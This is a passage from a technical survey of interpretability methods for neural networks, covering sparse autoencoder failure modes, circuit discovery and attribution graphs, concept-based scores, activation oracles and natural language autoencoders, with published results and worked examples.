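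Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, looked for combined features by training a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. The second SAE broke a feature for "Einstein" into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The combined feature could be more useful for studying what the model knows about Einstein, and the parts for studying how it represents nationality.

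In feature splitting, one feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Leask and colleagues cite earlier work in which a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into features for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. The narrower features may all be accurate, but an explanation needs more of them, and a researcher who finds only one may think the model's concept is much narrower than it is.

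Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose an SAE has one feature for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". The "lion" feature's direction can also encode that the word starts with L. The general feature then doesn't have to fire on "lion", so the SAE uses one fewer active feature. The label "starts with L" looks right on every passage that activates the general feature, but anyone using that feature to detect words that start with L will miss "lion".

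*A is for Absorption* (2024) measured both problems in the public SAEs for Gemma 2, using the task of identifying a word's first letter because the right answer is always known. To detect splitting, the researchers trained a classifier for each letter on the single most useful feature, then on the best two, and so on. Adding a second feature raised the score sharply for L, which indicates that the concept had split, but made little difference for N. They found more absorption in SAEs with larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active features.

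Testers can't detect absorption from passages that activate a feature, because the failures are all in passages where the feature doesn't activate. They have to write inputs based on the feature's label, as Huang and colleagues did for neurons.

### Different runs, different features

If SAEs found the model's own parts, two SAEs trained on the same data should learn the same features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on an MLP in Pythia 160M, a small open model. The SAEs saw the same data in the same order, differing only in their random starting weights. The researchers paired the features of the two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a pair as shared if its encoder weights and its decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction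 and 0 means a right angle.

Only 42% of the 32,768 features were shared between runs. Across nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others. Two runs of an SAE with 131,072 features on Llama 3 8B shared 30% of their features. Many of the unshared features had clear and accurate labels, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A readable feature can therefore be missing from the next run, so one run's dictionary is not a full list of the model's concepts.

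How many features recur between runs depends partly on the type of SAE. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller SAEs with the older penalty on the sum of activations, found that runs shared more than 90% of their features. Paulo and Belrose confirmed that SAEs with this penalty are more stable than TopK SAEs. Longer training also improved stability.

The learned features also depend on the size of the SAE's dictionary. Leask and colleagues moved features one at a time from larger SAEs into smaller ones and measured the effect on reconstruction. Features unlike any in the smaller SAE mostly improved reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had been missing information. Features similar to existing ones mostly made it worse, because the combined SAE then included the same information twice. Replacing the existing features with the similar new ones solved this. Since a larger dictionary both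 adds features and changes existing ones, Leask and colleagues advise trying several sizes and picking the one that suits the task.

The results so far on dictionary size and sparsity point in different directions:

| Change to the SAE | Error term | Absorption | Features shared between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger dictionary | Smaller | More | Fewer |
| Fewer active features | Larger | More | More |

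In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results on agreement between runs. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature of one SAE reappeared in the others. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of runs, though most features recurred in almost every run or almost none. The 75% is not directly comparable with the 42% from Pythia, because the dictionary was half the size, the layer was of a different kind, and a match required only similar decoder directions.

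Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing random sets of stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing sets of unstable features four times as large. They made the unstable sets larger because unstable features are less active. The labels of unstable features also tended to describe surface details. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of them, compared with 11.3% of the labels for stable features.

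Taken together, however, the unstable features covered much the same region of activation space in every run. In such cases, the region may be a better unit of explanation than any one feature in it.

Gerasimov and colleagues also built a new SAE from the features that recurred most often. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. Keeping only recurring features is a sensible default, but it risks missing rare behaviour. Unstable features are active less often, and one that hardly affects predictions on ordinary text could still matter a great deal on the few inputs where it fires.

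Agreement between runs needs to be tested separately, because other scores don't guarantee it. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that similar behavior between SAEs doesn't guarantee it either.

### Readable features from random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions whose weights had been replaced with random numbers. In many settings, particularly for the larger models, features from the random networks had label scores similar to those from the trained ones, even though the random networks had learned nothing for the features to explain.

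The labels may still have been accurate, because even a random network gives each token its own consistent list of numbers. An SAE can therefore find a feature for a single word, such as *river*, and the label "the word *river*" would describe it correctly. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random list every time it appeared, and label scores fell to about chance.

Another measure, the range of tokens a feature responds to, did distinguish the trained networks from the random ones. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while features in the random networks responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth. A feature that responds to many different words with a common meaning is therefore better evidence that the model learned something than one that responds to a single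 word, even if both have perfect labels.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested SAEs on data whose true features they knew. They made artificial 100-dimensional activations, each the sum of about 20 features from a set of 3,200. They gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and number of active features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, but the other three recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of which were among the most common.

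When all the features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, while another type of SAE recovered only 3 of 3,200 but still explained about 67% of the variance. So an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong features, and the choice of sparsity rule can determine whether it finds the right ones.

They then compared ordinary SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with SAEs whose feature directions started out random and could hardly move, since each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

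| Test | Ordinary SAE | Directions kept near random start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of predictions from labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In the last test, a successful edit might make the model place Paris in Japan but still answer that Parisians speak French.

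The "near random" restriction still lets directions change substantially. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to a concept at right angles to that point, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The restricted SAEs could therefore learn a good deal, and their encoders were unrestricted. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, explained variance fell to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6.

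The experiment is strong evidence that these four scores can't show whether an SAE has found the model's own features. It is much weaker evidence that SAEs learn nothing real, and Korznikov and colleagues describe it as a criticism of the tests rather than of SAEs. They suggest that anyone proposing a new kind of SAE should show that it clearly beats the restricted versions.

### Features against probes

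Someone who already knows which concept to look for can use a simpler method, a linear probe, which is a single direction trained on labelled examples such as harmful and harmless requests. The probe flags an input when its activation along that direction passes a threshold.

In 2025, Google DeepMind researchers reported that simple probes did better than SAE features at detecting harmful intent. Korznikov and colleagues cite this among several negative results for SAEs on practical tasks. The limitations described above make the probes' advantage unsurprising, since a probe can use everything in the activation, while a detector built on features loses whatever is in the error term. If "harmful intent" has split into many features, or a narrower feature has absorbed part of it, a detector that uses only a few features will also miss cases.

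Researchers who still use SAEs reply that features are useful for discovery. Training a probe requires a concept and labelled examples of it, so a probe can't reveal a concept that nobody thought to look for. An SAE produces candidate concepts without needing labelled examples, which is why auditors use features to get leads about a model. This is a convincing case for using SAEs in discovery, because a lead can be useful even if the feature behind it is unstable or incomplete. But it means giving up the claim that the dictionary lists what the model contains, and someone still has to test each lead by other means. Once a researcher has found a concept through a feature, a probe trained on that concept may well detect it better than the feature does.

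### Certifying an SAE as a stand-in

An explanation in features describes the SAE's reconstruction, so it applies to the model only if the reconstruction behaves like the original activation. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, propose a certificate for this. They insert the SAE's reconstructions at one layer, as when measuring loss recovered, and use the result to calculate an upper limit on the original model's loss on new text. Apart from a margin for sampling error, the limit is

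loss with the SAE + average change in loss + Δ × mismatch rate

The mismatch rate is how often new text needs a feature that never appeared in an earlier calibration set, and Δ is the largest possible difference in loss. The SAE passes if the limit is below the loss from assigning equal probability to every token in the vocabulary, which is 16.97 bits for Llama 3 8B. The original model's loss in this test is 5.29 bits.

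| Layer of Llama 3 8B | Loss with the SAE | Change in loss | Limit with unlimited test data | Same top token as the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.71 | 10.42 | 26.29 | 1% |
| 16 | 10.72 | 5.45 | 17.05 | 18% |
| 20 | 8.73 | 3.45 | 12.52 | 36% |
| 30 | 6.21 | 0.92 | 7.17 | 67% |

None of the four layers tested from 4 to 16 can pass, however much test data there is, but all four tested from 20 to 30 can. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal found that this was because the later SAEs were more accurate to begin with and the remaining layers amplified their errors less. In GPT-2 small, the choice of layer made much less difference.

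The standard for passing is low, since the SAE at layer 20 meets it despite changing the model's top choice of token 64% of the time. The limit also counts the change in loss twice, because the formula adds it to the loss with the SAE, which already includes it. The change in loss and the agreement on the top token are more informative than the certificate for deciding whether to rely on an SAE.

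The test itself may also partly explain the poor results for early layers. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept only the 64 strongest features at each position, even for SAEs trained with a different sparsity rule, and used texts of just 32 tokens. A user should repeat the measurements with the SAE's own sparsity rule and on the kind of text they want to explain.

They also kept every feature activation the same but assigned it to a different feature. The change in loss rose substantially in all three models they tested, so it matters which features are active and not just how many. As they point out, a dictionary that no one could read would be just as sensitive to this shuffling. The certificate doesn't test the labels, so an SAE could pass it with every feature mislabelled.

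## Explaining with circuits

A circuit describes parts of a model and the connections between them. Without the connections, even a perfectly accurate list of the features active on a prompt doesn't explain how the model gets from the prompt to its answer. Anyone who proposes a circuit is claiming that the model takes certain steps in a certain order, and that each step causes the next.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. The active features included ones for numbers ending in 6, numbers around 30 and sums ending in 5. In the circuit, some features work out the last digit while others estimate the size of the sum, and the two results combine to give 95. The circuit lets us predict something that a list of the active features would not, which is that suppressing the "ends in 6" features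 should disturb the last digit but not the estimate. When the researchers suppressed them, the model answered 98, with the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. But suppressing the "ends in 9" features gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest, so the circuit doesn't capture every detail.

Hu and colleagues distinguish between showing that a part matters, knowing what job it does, and knowing how the jobs depend on each other. In their example, mice preparing to move hold the plan in both hemispheres. When experimenters briefly silenced the planning area in one hemisphere, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced the area in both, activity had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. So either hemisphere can keep the plan and restore it to the other, which silencing only one would not have established.

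### From whole components to features

Researchers found the first language-model circuits by hand, including the 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small, using whole attention heads and MLPs as the nodes. A few dozen nodes fit in a diagram, and all of them are real parts of the model. But one head or MLP can do many unrelated jobs, so a name such as "name mover" describes what a head does on only one kind of sentence.

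ACDC, an algorithm that Arthur Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, automates the search for circuits. It uses a normal prompt and an altered prompt without the relevant information. Starting with all the connections between attention heads and MLPs, it runs the model on the normal prompt but replaces what one connection carries with the value from the altered prompt. If the output hardly changes, ACDC removes the connection. Either way, it then tests the next one.

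The circuit ACDC finds can depend on the order in which it tests connections. Suppose two connections carry the same information and either one is enough. ACDC removes the one it tests first, because the other makes up for the loss, and then keeps the second. Testing them in the opposite order would give a different circuit.

ACDC is also slow, because it has to run the model to test each connection, and Gemma 2 2B has more than 26,000 possible connections between its 234 heads and MLPs. Newer methods such as EAP-IG, which is based on Integrated Gradients, estimate the effects of all the connections together.

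A circuit made of connections needs to be tested with only those connections active. If the search keeps one connection from head A to head B, many evaluations still leave all of head A's other connections active. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that this can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

Samuel Marks and colleagues used SAE features as the nodes of a circuit, which makes each step easier to read but adds an error term at every layer where an SAE replaces the activations. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) built circuits this way in Gemma 2 2B. On their prompts, the SAE features left 6% of the variance unexplained at the first layer tested and 53% at layer 22. Li and Subramani held these error terms fixed, so the model still gave its original answers.

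Li and Subramani's feature circuits averaged 226 features, compared with 2,242 neurons for neuron circuits that mattered about as much to the tasks. Much of this difference probably comes from their method. They kept the top 10% of the units they scored on each example, which meant 10% of at most 31,100 features but 10% of 239,616 neurons. The difference is therefore probably weaker evidence than it seems against Arora and colleagues' finding that neurons are as sparse as features.

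### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph describes how the model produces one token on one prompt, whereas the circuits above describe a behaviour across many similar prompts. Researchers can make a graph for any prompt without first guessing what to look for, but they can't assume that it applies to other prompts.

Ameisen and colleagues build their graphs from a cross-layer transcoder. It imitates the model's MLPs, as ordinary transcoders do, but each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If x_l is the residual stream at layer l, the feature activations a_l and the imitated MLP output ŷ_l are

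a_l = JumpReLU(W_enc,l x_l)

ŷ_l = sum of W_dec,k→l a_k over all layers k up to l

Cross-layer transcoders make graphs shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph from ordinary transcoders, one per layer, had a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaced the chain with features in layer 1. But the longer graph showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the shorter graph could not. If these features also reinforce each other in the original model, the shorter graph misrepresents it.

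Training the transcoder takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip, for Gemma 2 2B, and 3,844 hours for the 9B version.

Substituting the transcoder for all the MLPs produces a replacement model. The largest replacement model for an 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The researchers excluded easy prompts by testing only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text could be higher. The 50% figure doesn't apply to Haiku, whose largest transcoder had a reconstruction error of 21.7%, nearly twice the 11.5% for the research model.

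A model that gives a different answer from the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer. For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore make a local replacement model, which includes error nodes that add back the part of each MLP output that the transcoder fails to reproduce. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on every other, at their values in the original model. The local model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. This match would hold however bad the transcoder was, so it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

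Freezing attention, along with the scaling factors that keep activations to a standard size, makes the graph much easier to read. Each connection then contributes a fixed amount, the source feature's activation times a weight, and a feature's input is the sum of these contributions. For example, a feature whose three connections contribute 2, 3 and −0.5 receives 4.5, and it becomes active if its threshold is below 4.5.

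But the graph shows only what information attention moved, not why. In one example, a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph traces the prediction "Sally" back to the earlier "Sally", but leaves out that attention picked out that word because the word before it was also "Aunt". For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph similarly did not show how the model identified the right answer. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases where this made their graphs "essentially useless".

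Error nodes cause a different kind of gap because they affect other nodes but have no inputs, so no one can trace them further back. When a request for malware used scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The model refused, but the graph could not show what in the request had led to the refusal. This problem is likely with unusual inputs, because a transcoder is probably least accurate on text unlike its training data.

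### From a graph to a diagram

A raw graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. They first ignore the signs of the contributions and turn them into shares, so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. They then multiply the shares along each path. If a word supplies 60% of a feature's input and that feature supplies half of the output's, the path has an influence of 0.3. With all the shares in a table A, the influence over paths of every length is

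A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Pruning keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, which typically leaves about 10% of the nodes and one in 500 connections. The next table is for one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym. The second column estimates how much of the input to the influential nodes comes from features and words still in the graph.

| Nodes kept | Share of important inputs accounted for |
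|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The graph also leaves out inactive features, although their inactivity can be part of the explanation. Haiku has "can't answer" features that other features suppress when it recognises a name. Explaining why Haiku made up an answer may require knowing why these features were off, but they appear in the graph only if the researcher suspects this and adds them.

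Many pruned graphs still have hundreds of nodes, so the researchers group similar features by hand into "supernodes". In the graph for the acronym of "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to "digital" in different contexts. The researchers grouped them into one supernode because only the word's first letter, D, mattered here. Grouping also helps with feature splitting, where one concept is spread across several features. In twelve prompts that Haiku completed with "during", no single feature was active every time, so only a group of features represents the idea "say *during*".

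The groups depend on the researcher's judgement. Ameisen and colleagues tried several automatic methods, but none could produce all the groupings they needed. Arora and colleagues did automate the grouping of neurons in *ADAG*, using 64 groups for a full set of questions about state capitals.

Feature labels can also be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues looked at example texts and labeled a feature "the sum ends in 5", when it actually represented "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9". They noticed the mistake only because they could check the feature on every two-digit addition problem, and such a complete check is impossible for a concept like harmful requests.

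They chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour the final diagrams explain, because the diagrams leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features for "this is a maths problem". The diagrams are the part of the method that most people read, but they have no faithfulness score, and the scores for the replacement model and the pruned graph don't apply to them.

### How well attribution graphs hold up

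Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs on 20 prompts by ablating every graph feature in the original model and measuring the effects on later features. The graphs' influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with these effects. They also made the same changes in the local replacement model and in the original. The effects were similar in direction one layer later (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for short chains of steps than for long ones.

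The experiments on particular graphs mostly gave the predicted results, but some of these were almost guaranteed. With attention frozen, suppressing one feature nearly always affects the features directly connected to it, because the graph's weights come from the same calculation as those effects. The informative results are effects two or more steps away and changes in the model's answer. The researchers also picked the range of layers where suppression had the most effect, and often had to push features below zero to change the answer.

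In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used this method to study how Haiku rhymes. They gave it the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line had begun, although the researchers had expected the model to choose a rhyme only at the end of that line. Suppressing these features and activating one for "green" at the line break changed the prediction for the last word. The same change at other positions had no effect, which is good evidence about the order of the model's steps.

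"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports features for planned words in only about half of the poems examined. The model may not always plan, or the transcoder that supplies the features may have had none for some of the planned words. The attribution graphs can't distinguish between these explanations.

Lindsey and colleagues, who developed attribution graphs, informally estimate that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and even in those they think they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The method is better suited to looking for interesting mechanisms across many prompts than to explaining one important answer.

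### A simpler replacement model for images

Graphs for image models are even larger, because these models divide each image into hundreds of patches. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) simplifies the graph by connecting SAE features in one layer's residual stream directly to features in the next, leaving out the attention heads and MLPs between them. It also averages each feature over all the patches. A circuit then takes a few seconds to compute, but it can't show which head moved the information or which part of the image it came from.

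They tested circuits on 1,500 photographs with three models. The table gives faithfulness in percent, averaged over a range of circuit sizes.

| Circuit | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 30.2 | 27.5 | 27.0 |
| Neurons, improved search | 61.4 | 42.8 | 32.4 |
| Features, basic search | 64.9 | 58.9 | 50.7 |
| Features, improved search | 94.1 | 85.1 | 82.3 |

The improved search selects features by their connections to those already in the circuit and corrects for noisy gradients. The basic search uses the same simplified graph, so the gain in faithfulness comes from these changes to the search. Kim and colleagues did not compare their circuits with attribution graphs for language models, so the results don't establish which method is more faithful.

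The comparison with neurons may also be unfair, because the neurons appear to be coordinates of the residual stream, which has no privileged basis.

Kim and colleagues also checked the connections by ablating a circuit's features in one layer and measuring how much its later features weakened. Those features weakened by about 54% on average, compared with 31% to 36% for random circuits. So the connections reflect real effects, but much of the later features' activation comes from outside the circuit, even when the circuit reproduces the output well.

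### Stable across inputs or specific to a task

A circuit for addition should use mostly the same parts on every addition problem, and removing it should harm addition more than other tasks. Li and Subramani call these properties consistency and specificity. They tested for both on six tasks in five models with up to four billion parameters.

Each task has 1,000 examples, and each example's set contains the 10% of units with the highest estimated importance. The task's circuit consists of the units that appear in at least half of these sets. Reuse is the average share of an example's set that belongs to the task's circuit. The specificity gap is the drop in accuracy from ablating the task's own circuit, minus the average drop from ablating the circuits of the other five tasks.

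The results for Gemma 2 2B, the one model they also tested with SAE features, were:

| Nodes in the circuit | Reuse | Specificity gap (% of original accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLPs | 91–100%, depending on the task | −0.2 |
| MLP neurons | 9.4% | 29.7 |
| SAE features | 17.3% | 28.3 |

Li and Subramani found that circuits of heads and MLPs were consistent but not specific, while the reverse was true of circuits of neurons or features. Across all five models, median reuse was 88.6% for heads and MLPs and 3.9% for neurons. The pattern was similar when they used mean ablation instead of zero ablation.

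The cut-off explains much of Gemma's result for large components. The top 10% is about 24 heads and MLPs, and on average 20 to 24 of these were MLPs, out of only 26 in the model. So any two tasks would share most of their circuits, and removing nearly every MLP would ruin performance on almost any task. With RelP in place of EAP-IG, Gemma's circuits had more attention heads and the gap rose to about 13 points. But the MLPs are probably not the whole explanation, because in the Llama and Qwen models the gap stayed close to zero with either method, even though heads made up about half or more of most circuits.

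Even when reuse is low, the model could be solving each example by the same steps. On the indirect-object task, ablating the 256 features that Gemma's circuits had in common left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each example's own top features made the correct name far less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary. This makes sense if features for "Mary" do in one sentence what features for "Frodo" do in another.

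The method of estimating importance also had a large effect on the circuit. For circuits of heads and MLPs, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped with an average Jaccard index of 0.23. The EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did.

### Several circuits for the same behaviour

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation passes the usual tests. They used networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

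More than one circuit reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, and a single circuit could have more than one valid interpretation. The following made-up example shows how two interpretations can fit the same neurons:

| Inputs | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

If we count neuron 1 as "on" above 0.5 and neuron 2 as "on" above 2.5, neuron 1 detects that at least one input is true and neuron 2 that both are. The network then outputs "at least one, but not both". If we count each neuron as "on" above 1.5, neuron 1 copies the first input and neuron 2 the second, and a later step compares them. Both accounts give the right output every time, but they differ on where the logic happens.

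Copying neuron 1's value from one input to another could distinguish these two accounts, because they sometimes predict different outputs. Méloux and colleagues therefore also tested candidate algorithms by looking for neurons whose values they could swap between inputs with exactly the effects each algorithm predicts. Several algorithms passed this test perfectly, and one algorithm could match several different sets of neurons. So even this strict causal test did not show which algorithm the network used or which neurons carried it out.

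Exhaustive checks like this are impossible in a language model, but Makou and colleagues found a similar problem in language models. They used ACDC to find 75 circuits in five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was always to copy a token from earlier in a sequence, with tokens ranging from common to rare. The circuits for common and rare tokens had different connections, from which a reader could easily conclude that the model handles them differently.

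When the researchers tested each circuit on the other tokens, they found no reliable evidence of this. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by circuits for most frequency ranges gave at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. Repeating the search with tokens of similar frequency also produced different circuits. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small models to follow two different rules. The tests distinguished the circuits for each rule, but they could still have missed small differences, or differences between features inside a component.

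In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou and colleagues changed the inputs but kept the same search method, and found that circuits can look different and still do the same thing. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven reasonable choices in the analysis and produced circuits that were not functionally interchangeable. The two results may be compatible, because the papers varied different things. Rerunning one method on new data is therefore not enough to show that a circuit is robust.

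### What a non-unique circuit can still establish

One response is to stop expecting a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that someone could require only that an explanation predicts the model's behaviour or helps to control it. By that standard, two circuits can both be good explanations. This standard may be enough for fixing an error, but not for finding out why the model made it, because the two circuits may imply different causes.

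Another response, suggested by Makou and colleagues, is to repeat the search and keep the connections that appear in most runs. These are better supported than the rest, but the model may need them for every task. In Llama 3.2 3B, Li and Subramani found 17 components shared by all six tasks, including a head that mostly attends to the marker at the start of the text. A connection that recurs across runs should therefore also pass a test of specificity before anyone treats it as part of the mechanism for one task.

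The order of steps in a circuit may be more stable than the components that carry them out. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which the algorithm stayed about the same across training and model sizes while the components changed. For a question about a state capital, Arora and colleagues found the same two steps in Llama's neurons that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Haiku's features. Agreement across different models and units is stronger evidence for the steps than repeating the same method would be.

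How much evidence a circuit needs depends on the claim:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| These parts are enough for the behaviour on these inputs | High faithfulness when only the chosen connections are running |
| This part does a particular job | An experiment where other possible jobs predict a different result |
| The model uses these steps and not others | Tests that the most plausible alternatives fail |
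| Two tasks use different mechanisms | Each circuit works on its own task but not on the other |
| The model does not use some piece of information | Changing the information has no effect on the output |

A circuit on its own can't show that something had no influence on the model's output. Suppose a graph traces a refusal to features for toxic language and includes nothing about the demographic group in the request. The group could still have influenced the refusal through an error node, the frozen attention patterns or a path that the researchers pruned. To find out, they would have to change the group, leave the rest of the request alone, and see whether the model still refuses.

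## Explaining in words

Neurons, features and circuits need labels before most people can understand them. In the methods described so far, researchers choose the parts first and then label them. Researchers can also start with words, either by choosing a concept and looking for it in the activations or by training a language model to describe an activation directly.

### Concepts that people choose

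A researcher can test whether an image classifier uses stripes by collecting photographs with and without stripes and training a linear probe to separate the classifier's activations on the two sets. Researchers call the probe's direction a concept vector. A method called TCAV then measures how much the score for a class, such as "zebra", changes when the activation moves slightly along that direction. The concept vector has a clear meaning because a person defined it with examples.

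The drawback is coverage. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, pointed out that ten concepts can all matter to a prediction and still leave most of it unexplained. People may also choose concepts that confirm what they already believe about the model. Yeh and colleagues proposed a score for whether a set of concepts is enough:

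(accuracy from the concepts alone − accuracy of guessing) / (model's accuracy − accuracy of guessing)

To get the first accuracy, they reduce each activation to a list of how strongly it matches each concept. They train a small network to turn the list back into an activation, which the rest of the original model uses to make its prediction. If guessing is right 10% of the time, the model 90% and the concepts alone 74%, the score is (0.74 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10), or 0.8. They call this a completeness score, but it measures whether the chosen parts are enough, as faithfulness does in the earlier formulas, and higher is better.

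The score can also detect concepts that matter only in combination. Suppose a model reads several coin flips and outputs whether the number of heads is odd, and each flip is a concept. Someone who knows every flip but one can only guess the output, so that set of concepts scores 0, while the full set scores 1. TCAV tests one concept at a time, so it might find that none of them matters.

A high score means the concepts contain enough information to recover the right answers, but the model may not use this information, because the small network in the middle can compute the answers differently from the model. Methods that generate text have a similar problem.

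### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The researcher inserts an activation into the oracle's input in place of the numbers for a word, and adds a question such as "What language is this text in?" Adam Karvonen and colleagues introduced the name in 2025, building on an earlier method, LatentQA.

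Training an oracle requires questions with known answers. The LatentQA data is built from conversations in which a model is instructed to behave a certain way, for example to bring up quantum mechanics. Researchers take activations from the conversation and ask the oracle about the model's behaviour, using the instruction to determine the correct answer. Oracles do better if they are first trained on a simpler task, such as reproducing the few dozen tokens that came before the activation.

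An objection to this practice is that the oracle may answer by rewriting the text the model was processing, which an auditor already has. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes this as the usual objection to any method that turns activations into text.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained oracles for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and found that rewording a question could move the scores by 10% in either direction. The oracles also confidently invented answers. In one case about bypassing electronic locks, an oracle gave an unrelated reason about how memorable a brand name was.

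Such errors are harder to spot when the auditor asks a question, because the oracle can give a plausible answer based on the question without using the activation. An auditor might ask, for example, whether the model represents the user as Russian. As with a probe, the auditor also has to know what to look for.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without being asked anything in particular. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build it from two copies of the model they want to explain:

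- The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt, and writes a few short passages about it.
- The reconstructor reads only those passages and tries to produce the original activation. It keeps the model's layers up to the one that the activation came from.

At first, the verbalizer writes nonsense, because its earlier training never included an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore give both models a warm start. They cut texts off at random points and have Claude Opus 4.5 list the features that a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce this list from the activation at the cut-off point, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the list. Claude has access to the text but not the activation, so the verbalizer starts by learning to imitate Claude's guesses. After the warm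 start, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is typically 0.3 to 0.4.

The researchers then train the two models together to minimise

Loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

where h is the activation, z is the verbalizer's text and R(z) is the activation that the reconstructor produces from it. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. In the version for open models, it writes several texts for each activation, and training makes the ones with smaller errors more likely. If three texts have errors of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the third gets the most encouragement, whether or not its claims are true. An extra penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to its original style. The finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

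Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the objective doesn't require the text to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation. The two models could develop a private code, or the verbalizer could copy the input. In early runs without a warm start, some verbalizers wrote garbled text while FVE kept rising. The finished verbalizers sometimes quote sentences from the input, but they can't copy all of it, because their texts are limited to under 500 tokens and training included longer inputs.

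NLAs also require a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so covering every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical.

### What the developers checked

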